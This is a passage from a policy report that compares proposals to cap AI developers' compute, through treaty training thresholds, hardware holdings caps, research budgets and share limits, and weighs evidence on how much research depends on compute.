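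- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, they would ban training runs.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP**, they would ban further training of models that already exist.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, a developer would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, training would need no permission.

These limits are very low by current standards. The illustrative firm's whole fleet performs 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes.

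The hardware rules exist to make the training rules enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster would count as larger if it were faster than 16 H100s or had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

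Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s because that many, working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

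The draft sets no ceiling on the total compute a company may hold. A developer could keep a million chips in declared sites and use them to run existing models. But the coalition could limit annual chip production, slow the chips or the links between them, and order owners to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

### The case for limiting hardware

Hardware is physical, and governments have long experience of limiting physical stocks. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warship tonnage and led the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships, and the START treaty of 1991, which limited nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. They concede that these precedents show only that states can agree to such limits, and that a similar limit might still fail for AI.

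Chips are also hard to make in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. As Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026), this concentration makes new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and governments should preserve it.

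A developer that lacks hardware needs time to get more, and how much depends on what is missing. New factories and power supplies take years. Installing delivered chips in a finished building is much faster. Epoch AI reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to do this in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A capped developer that handed its surplus chips to a cloud company could lease them back almost at once. Hardware limits are slow both to take effect and to reverse only if they reduce the number of chips in existence or prevent new ones from being made.

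For AI-driven research, the main advantage of a cap on installed compute is that a regulator need not decide what any job is for. A ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents applies to experiments, training runs and research agents alike, whatever the developer calls them. A cap on training runs would not cover the agents. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a model good enough to do AI research could drive rapid progress without any large training run. A cap on installed compute would still limit how many copies of that model a developer could run, because that number depends on how many chips it has.

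### What halving the fleet does to research

The illustrative firm has 1 million H100-equivalents, of which 650,000 go to research. If a regulator halves the fleet to 500,000, how much compute is left for research depends on which work the firm protects.

| The firm's choice | Research | Customers | Other work | Change in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect customers and other work | 150,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | −77% |
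| Keep the old proportions | 325,000 | 125,000 | 50,000 | −50% |
| Drop customers only | 400,000 | 0 | 100,000 | −38% |
| Drop everything except research | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | −23% |

A 15% share cap would bring research down to 150,000 at the firm's present size. To be sure of the same result by capping installed compute, the regulator would have to cut the entire fleet by 85%, to 150,000.

Supporters of holdings caps can reply that no firm would abandon its customers, because customers pay for the chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its lease on xAI's hardware costs up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Calero describes a loop in which revenue attracts investment and investment pays for research, so a firm that dropped its customers to do more research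 would soon struggle to fund that research.

This makes the last two rows of the table unlikely in ordinary times, but it doesn't make the first row likely. The smaller fleet costs about $8.5 billion a year to rent instead of $17 billion, at the price assumed earlier, so the firm needs less revenue to pay for it. The firm could also raise prices and drop free users first, which would release many chips with only a modest loss of income. Extra revenue is worth less to a firm that can't use it to buy more chips. Google and Meta can also fund research from advertising.

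The reply is weakest when the cap matters most. If a firm believed that a few months of automated research would put it far ahead of its competitors, it might accept heavy losses during that time. A regulator could require the firm to keep serving customers, but would then have to check how the firm used its chips, as it would under a usage cap.

Still, a firm can move each chip from serving customers to research only once. If the regulator had frozen the fleet at 1,000,000 H100-equivalents instead of halving it, the firm could have increased its research compute by 54% by moving every chip to research, but no further. Without a cap, if the firm quadrupled its fleet in a year, as OpenAI did, and kept the same 65% share on research, it would have 2.6 million H100-equivalents for research. A freeze therefore becomes a serious restriction for a fast-growing developer within a year or so, even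 if the developer moves every chip to research. Better chips would weaken this result if the cap's unit didn't account for chip performance.

### Whose chips count?

A workable rule would count each chip against the company that decides what runs on it, since some developers rent their chips and others own more than they use for AI research. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic would count towards Anthropic's total, not Google's.

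The rule also has to cover short rentals and future contracts. A developer could otherwise rent 300,000 extra chips for a month of research and return them before the next inventory. Counting the most compute a developer holds at any point in each period would prevent this. Contracts for later delivery don't need to count toward the cap until the chips are available, but a duty to report them would give the regulator early warning. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google.

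A developer may also benefit from chips it doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers and shares some of the revenue with OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that including this hardware would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. If the cap left such hardware out, the illustrative firm could license its models to a cloud company that would serve the customers and share the revenue, and use all 500,000 of its own chips for research. That would largely defeat the argument that firms must reserve chips for their customers. A strict cap would have to count every chip that runs a developer's models, whoever operates it.

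Cloud companies that develop AI themselves are the hardest case for a holdings cap. Google can move chips from ranking advertisements to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, without signing a contract. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside observers estimated in the middle of that year that it split its chips roughly equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems. A regulator could count all the chips such a company uses internally, but that would penalise it for running a search engine or a social network. If the regulator counted only the chips the AI laboratory uses, somebody would have to judge which jobs belong to the laboratory, and the cap would lose much of its simplicity.

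Any per-company limit also gives companies a reason to split. The illustrative firm could keep all its hardware by becoming two firms with 500,000 H100-equivalents each, both within the cap. If the two shared their findings, they could do almost as much research as before, because each could use algorithms the other discovered. Only training runs too big for either firm would be hindered. Calero therefore proposes counting the compute of related entities together.

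A cap could use wording from the moratorium bill, which covers any entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under the common control of" another. The bill applies this test only to connected sites, whereas a cap would need to apply it across the whole country, and probably abroad. A cap would also need to cover companies that pool their research but have separate owners, since checking ownership alone would not show that they work together.

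### Training across several sites

A limit on cluster size relies on large training runs needing large clusters, which is becoming less true. In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, so the connections between them can be much slower.

Developers have lawful reasons to train across several sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that it is easier to find two gigawatts of power in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. But the same methods also help anyone who wants to stay under a threshold by spreading chips over several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

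In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, another MIRI researcher, simulates a rich developer that keeps every site within the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. He finds that it could still exceed the training thresholds in existing laws and proposals. The developer would pay considerably more than for a normal run and get a weaker model for the same computation, and both penalties grow at the largest scales. A developer with no legal alternative may still choose this method. The simulated runs are much larger than any published distributed run, the largest of which used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

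Researchers have mostly abandoned the idea of limiting bandwidth between chips. Rahman thinks these limits are too easy to evade, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites evidence that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Rahman instead recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, because a site with little memory cannot train a large model efficiently. He would combine these limits with chip tracking and whistleblower protections.

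Barnett suggests that if a memory limit proved insufficient, governments could reduce the permitted cluster size, though this would require more intrusive tracking. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. Barnett would also steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres, so that fewer small clusters exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that small clusters must also be monitored once they can work together.

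A cap on a developer's total compute avoids this problem because it counts every chip, wherever it is. It also restricts research that a limit on cluster size would barely affect. Under a cluster limit, the illustrative firm could divide its 650,000 research chips into 65 separate clusters of 10,000 and keep running its agents and most of its experiments as before.

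## How would a cap on compute usage work?

To set a usage cap, a regulator chooses which activity to limit, how much computation to allow and over what period. The developer records what its chips do, adds up the computation used for that activity and stops the activity when it reaches the limit. The published designs differ mainly in how much of the developer's work they count.

### A limit on each training run

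A cap on training runs covers the least compute. It is also the easiest to apply, because a developer can calculate a run's FLOP in advance. But even if the cap counts every stage of training, Calero estimates that final runs use only about 10% of a developer's research compute. If that holds for the illustrative firm, final runs take about 8 × 10^26 of the 8.2 × 10^27 FLOP it uses for research each year, and even a ban on them would not restrict the other 90%.

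The 10% figure rests on little evidence. Calero concedes in a footnote that it comes from one estimate for one company in one year, plus some disclosures by smaller Chinese companies. We can check it roughly against Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which at 40% utilisation perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year. If half of that went to research, Anthropic would have to train seven or eight models with 10^26 FLOP each to use a tenth of its research compute. So a tenth is plausible, but it may be too high for Anthropic. Kaplan's figures also imply that a training-run cap of 10^26 FLOP would have permitted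 most of the year's Claude models.

While the cap held back the largest runs, the company's staff and agents could keep looking for better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". The company accumulates discoveries it has not yet used in a big model, and progress may jump when it trains one. A training-run cap would slow some of this research, because certain ideas work only at scale. Calero's example is reasoning, which researchers could not have made work on a model as small as GPT-2, however many experiments they ran.

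OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a related limit in November 2026. Developers would agree not to push pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. This would limit a result of training instead of the compute used, but it has a similar gap because, as Kaplan points out, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of pacing, partly because developers could game it.

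### A yearly budget for all research

Calero's own proposal, published in June 2026, covers the other nine-tenths. A regulator would set a ceiling on the computation each company may use for research and development in a year. Companies would pay a tax that rises as they approach the ceiling, except for small companies, which would pay nothing. A separate limit would apply to each training run. A company could get a higher ceiling if its safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress, were approved. Calero does not specify how high the ceiling should be.

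The limit on single training runs is a backstop to the research budget. Suppose the illustrative firm has a research budget of 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, half its present use. Without the backstop, it could spend the whole budget on one training run, using 41 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. The backstop also works sooner, because it immediately restricts what a developer can gain from size alone. A research budget slows the discovery of better algorithms, and that slowdown takes time to affect the models. Finally, a company that tried to pass off research as customer service would have more trouble disguising a giant training run than thousands of small experiments.

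Calero acknowledges that a budget of the same size for every company restrains only the leaders. A competitor that uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year for research would not have to cut back under the illustrative budget and could catch up, which may make some risks worse. Discoveries also spread between companies through publications and other channels. If enough discoveries spread, a regulator might need to cap the whole industry's usage as well as each company's.

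The main attraction of a research budget is that it slows AI-driven research without taking AI away from everyone else. If the budget halves the illustrative firm's research, the firm can move the 325,000 H100-equivalents this frees to its customers, who would then have 575,000 instead of 250,000. Westover and Sheffield also see a benefit in serving outsiders, because wide access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

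A budget also helps only if compute drives research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it does. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. After accounting for that extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This estimate is inferred from a model of how research works rather than measured. If it is right, limiting research compute, through either a budget or a holdings cap, would limit one of the main causes of the acceleration.

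### Which jobs count as research?

A cap on research compute needs a definition of research. Larsen and Dean count any compute that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. They name four central activities:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering training data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company in support of any of these

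The last item, internal inference, is the easiest to overlook because a model writing code for a researcher uses the hardware in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. Internal inference includes coding agents, tests of new models, and the task attempts a model learns from during reinforcement learning. Larsen and Dean would divide it by purpose, counting agents that work on better algorithms towards the cap but not agents that work only on safety.

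If a cap exempted agents, a developer would have a strong incentive to expand their use, though the exemption may seem harmless now. Anthropic now publishes some figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At the illustrative firm, 12% would be 78,000 of 650,000 H100-equivalents.

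A simple model shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

Here L is research labour, from people or AI, and E is the compute for experiments. Suppose agents do all the research and doubling the number of agents doubles the work done. The firm then progresses fastest by giving 55% of its research chips (357,500 H100-equivalents) to agents and 45% (292,500) to experiments. The table shows what happens when a regulator halves the compute for agents, for experiments, or for both, and the firm moves its spare research chips to any use the cap doesn't cover.

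| What the regulator halves | Agents | Experiments | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 178,750 | 146,250 | −50% |
| Experiments only | 503,750 | 146,250 | −12% |
| Agents only | 178,750 | 471,250 | −15% |

In this model, a cap that exempts agents would lose about three-quarters of its effect. A cap on agents alone would be only slightly more effective, which matters because Anthropic has discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents. The numbers depend on how well extra agents can substitute for missing experiments. If they substitute poorly, capping experiments alone would slow research more than the table's estimates.

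### Hard cases

Calero's general rule is that a job counts as research if the company controls or pays for the compute and the results benefit its research. In principle, this includes generating synthetic data. A developer that runs a model to write textbooks for training its next model is doing research, even though the chips perform the same operations when a customer orders a textbook. The rule excludes some internal work, such as running a model for the finance department, unless the results are later used in research.

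It is harder to cap a developer's use of models it rents from others. Suppose two developers each run 100,000 H100-equivalents of research agents for the other, for a fee. Each could record the work as serving a customer, and both would get a large amount of research done outside their caps. Calero's rule prevents this by counting the purchase against the buyer's cap. The AI Futures Project proposes a simpler rule, that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data. Drafters would have to say whether "data" includes program code, since code is much of what a rented research agent produces. Lifland adds that a company could have its own public model do research outside the company and then bring the results back in.

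Compute used to serve customers can later contribute to research if the company keeps records of the conversations and trains on them. Larsen and Dean count that compute as research, even if the company paraphrases the conversations before training on them. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would ban such training. A ban is easier to state, but it would stop companies from learning from how people use their products. If the compute is counted instead, a company may decide to train on old conversations months after it has reported the compute as customer service. It would then have to correct the old report or count the compute in the current period.

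Most disputes would probably concern work that makes models both safer and more capable. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Larsen and Dean count all such work as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield reason similarly, preferring to count some harmless work rather than exempt work that speeds up AI. They exempt only narrow safety activities and narrow product development, and would consider dropping those exemptions if people could not agree on how to apply them. They also disregard jobs that need very little compute.

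Under a rule this strict, a safety team whose work might improve the models would have to compete with the teams trying to improve them for the limited compute the cap allows. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition would count all the computing an AI company does. That definition would be nearly impossible to evade, but it would turn the usage cap into a limit on the company's total computation, so the cap would no longer free compute for customers or safety researchers.

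A preference for over-counting partly answers the main objection to usage caps, which is that somebody must judge the purpose of each job. The company understands its research far better than any regulator does, and it gains whenever it can describe a research job as something else. Each mistake matters more as the cap tightens. If the illustrative firm may use 150,000 H100-equivalents for research and uses another 50,000 for research labelled as safety work, it has mislabelled only 5% of its fleet but increased its research compute by a third.

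### Minimum shares for other uses

The AI Futures Project's proposal of August 2026 tries to avoid the problem by regulating every use of compute except capabilities research. It requires developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. For the illustrative firm, those minimums are 700,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents. The firm could use the remaining 50,000 however it liked, so its compute for capabilities research would fall by at least 92%.

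An inspector would not need to decide whether any job advances capabilities. Serving customers is fairly easy to recognise, because somebody outside the company sends the request and receives the answer. Safety research is much harder to recognise, so the inspector would check only that the company had published the code and the results. A company would have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

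The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the compute produced useful safety research and then raise the minimum to 25%. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions. A company could also donate compute to independent safety groups. A 25% minimum would be a large increase for Anthropic, which used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in the July week, or about 4% of all its compute if research takes two-thirds of the total.

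A company that must publish its experiments may avoid running them on its best models and code, so others may learn little about the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project admits this and is unsure how much secrecy to allow. Publishing also passes any capability gains to domestic and foreign competitors. In its projections, the group assumes that the safety research speeds up capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to them would. On that assumption, the illustrative firm's effective research compute would be 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 50,000, and the cut would be 85%.

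The shares also need careful definition. In the example that Larsen and Dean published three months later, idle chips and misuse monitors take up 11% of a company's compute, more than twice what the minimums leave over. The August figures work only if the total excludes idle chips and the monitors count as part of serving customers. The rules also need the bans on buying AI-generated data and training on customer traffic, because without them a company could use the 70% to support its research. The minimums reduce the work of classification, but inspectors would still have to check that the customers were real and that their traffic was not used as training data.

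Raising the customer minimum to 100% would create a pause, and a company would have to leave idle any chips its customers did not need. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that a government could impose quickly. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause began, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

A minimum for safety research alone would not necessarily slow capabilities research, because a company could take the compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. In his main case, if the probability of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. This weakens the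 case for taking safety compute from capabilities research. However, the regulator in Gan's model sets a deadline for every advance in capability, which rules out the long delays that many supporters of pacing want, and the findings depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

### The 15% share cap

The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026 limits capabilities research directly. They give an example of what a company would disclose before and after it shifts its compute. The company in the second column has a 20% limit, somewhat looser than the one they propose.

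| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse monitors | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit applies to capabilities research and the customer traffic that feeds it, which together fall from 66% of compute to 20%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, that means going from 660,000 to 200,000. In the example, the freed compute is spread so that the amounts for customers, monitors and other research each grow about 2.7-fold. A 15% limit doesn't require that split, so a company could give all the freed compute to its customers, if enough of them were willing to pay, and leave safety research at 4%.

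The starting figures are fairly realistic. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, but if capabilities research took even half of Anthropic's compute, a 15% cap would require cutting that research's compute by 70%.

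Compared with the August minimums, the November cap allows three times as much capabilities research and gives the company more freedom with the rest of its compute. It also brings back the classification problem, because a company can stay under 15% by labeling research as something else. Larsen and Dean would have AI systems and people classify the jobs, and outside auditors check their work. They accept that no definition will be exact, as long as a company cannot use supposedly harmless internal compute to make large gains in capability. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven research by about a year.

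A regulator could combine the two designs by capping capabilities research at 15% and also requiring a minimum share for customers, which would leave less internal compute to classify. If the illustrative firm had to give its customers 70%, inspectors would have to examine the remaining 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of those would already count as capabilities research, so the firm could mislabel at most the other 150,000.

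### Caps that wait for a threshold

All these limits could apply immediately, but IFP would wait until there was evidence of danger. In August 2026, it proposed that the government identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that activity. These resources could go towards serving customers and developing new applications, or research that makes AI safer and society better able to withstand its effects. IFP stresses that progress under such a system could still be much faster than today.

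The appeal of this approach is as much political as technical, because people who doubt that AI will automate its own research can support a rule that would have no effect if they are right. But IFP has not set the thresholds or said how much compute a company would have to move, so a government could use any of the other designs within IFP's framework.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, does name a number. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Companies would commit a quarter of their compute to safety once a model reached 205 points. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in 2026, scores 169, and a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project puts AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work at about 210. The commitment would therefore begin very late, and ptd concedes that it would not be enough,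 but defends it as something companies might actually accept.

A company would still have to track its compute before the threshold is reached. If research accelerated within weeks of the threshold, a company that had never separated research from other work would have to build its records when the cap was already supposed to apply. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". It began publishing its own figures in September 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Other developers could do the same without agreeing on any cap.

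## How much does AI research slow down when it gets less compute?

A cap on research compute can slow AI progress only to the extent that research depends on compute. The best evidence that this dependence is weak comes from the history of methods that language models already use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations and estimates how much compute each took to develop. All of them were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Five of the innovations show the range.

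| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of most current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Cuts the traffic between processor and memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
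| ZeRO | Spreads the data needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

These amounts are tiny by today's standards. The illustrative firm's fleet, at 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in a tenth of a second.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 innovations would have fitted under a limit of 8 H100s, and about half under a limit on total computation equal to what GPT-2 took to train, around 10^21 FLOP. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors needed plenty of chips for a short test but did not have to train a model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight. Nobody proposes a cap that tight for a frontier developer. A 15% share cap would leave the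 illustrative firm 150,000 H100-equivalents for research, almost 19,000 times Barnett's 8-H100 limit.

However, among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends last until 2028, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Those H100s would still be less than 1% of the hardware that the 15% cap would leave.

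The published experiments are also mostly the ones that worked. Denain and Wu describe a long and expensive exploration before the final training run, in which companies test ideas at several scales and train models they never release. Barnett accepts that the inventors used at least as much compute as the estimates. But they may have needed less than the estimates, since researchers with less compute would run smaller tests and abandon the unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out closed models and everything after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

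A more basic problem is that the study considers each innovation separately. A regulator wants to know how fast a developer can find new ones, and a developer has to test many ideas on the same chips. Suppose a useful test takes 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month. The illustrative firm can now run 650 such tests at once, and under a 15% cap it could run 150. It could still run every test, but it would get through them less than a quarter as fast.

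### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can also mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites AI developers who say that many ideas do well in small tests and then disappoint in larger ones. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training.

One of Epoch AI's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of its text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious. It became important as models grew. An idea like this takes little compute to invent, but a developer may need a large model to discover that it is useful.

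Epoch AI thinks that a few changes that help more at larger scale may account for much of the measured efficiency gain, although better training data may also explain a large part. If that is right, some of what looks like software progress comes from bigger training runs. A cap that kept runs small would then slow progress even if researchers had just as many new ideas.

A cap on total research compute can still allow large runs. With 150,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, the illustrative firm could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days if it stopped all its other research, or in two and a half months if it used a quarter of its allowance. So it could still test scale-dependent ideas, though far fewer of them.

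Some developers already work with far less compute than their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The progress of companies with less compute is a poor guide to the effects of a cap, because they can read the leaders' papers and train on the output of the leaders' models. A cap that also slowed the leaders would leave these companies less to copy.

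### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

A developer that loses compute can put more thought into each experiment. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company short of one can largely manage with the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole effort. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

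The usual formula for research effort F is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula turns into F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.45 and 0.55, is of this type.

The table shows what the formula implies when the two inputs have equal weight and research effort starts at 1.

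| σ | A tenth of the compute | Ten times the labour | Both changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

With current labour, a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of about 2 to 10. The range in the last column is much wider. If labour is a good substitute for compute, a company with ten times as many researchers and a tenth of the compute would do research 3.5 times as fast as before, and the cap would have failed.

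In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their simpler version compares compute per employee with the ratio of pay to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies responded by buying so much more compute per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58.

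The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The number of such experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments anyway, which suggests that staff could not replace them. In this version σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs experiments and staff in fixed proportions.

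Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In their second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took less than half of OpenAI's research compute that year. The disagreement between the two versions is still informative because it depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Barnett's data suggest that they often can, though the evidence on scale-dependent ideas suggests there are exceptions.

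### Is there a speed limit for automated research?

If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers a company adds. As labour grows without limit, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero and, with equal weights, the speed of research approaches 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level. This limit is 2 times the present speed for σ = 0.5, about 6 times for σ = 0.71, 32 times for σ = 0.83 and 1,024 times for σ = 0.91.

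Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the comparison is misleading because economists usually observe changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The economists' data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey, eight human AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

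Davidson's most interesting argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the compute they need grows as the frontier advances. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good point, but the number of researchers and the compute for smaller experiments both grew enormously over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of having capacity for fewer near-frontier experiments.

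Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the present speed or higher. He excludes lower values mainly because he judges, partly from conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. On this view, compute would probably not hold back automated research in its early stages. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of an "intelligence explosion" in which software improvements alone raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

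A freeze on holdings would keep hardware fixed, so if Davidson is right, it might not prevent a very fast acceleration. A cut is more promising because, for any ρ below 0, the ceiling on research speed is proportional to compute. At ρ = −0.2, a tenfold cut would lower the ceiling from 32 times the present speed to 3.2 times. Compute also matters more as labour becomes plentiful. In the same formula, losing 1% of its compute would slow a company's research by 0.5% at today's balance of compute and labour, and by 0.8% with 1,000 times as much labour.

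### What sped up Anthropic's research?

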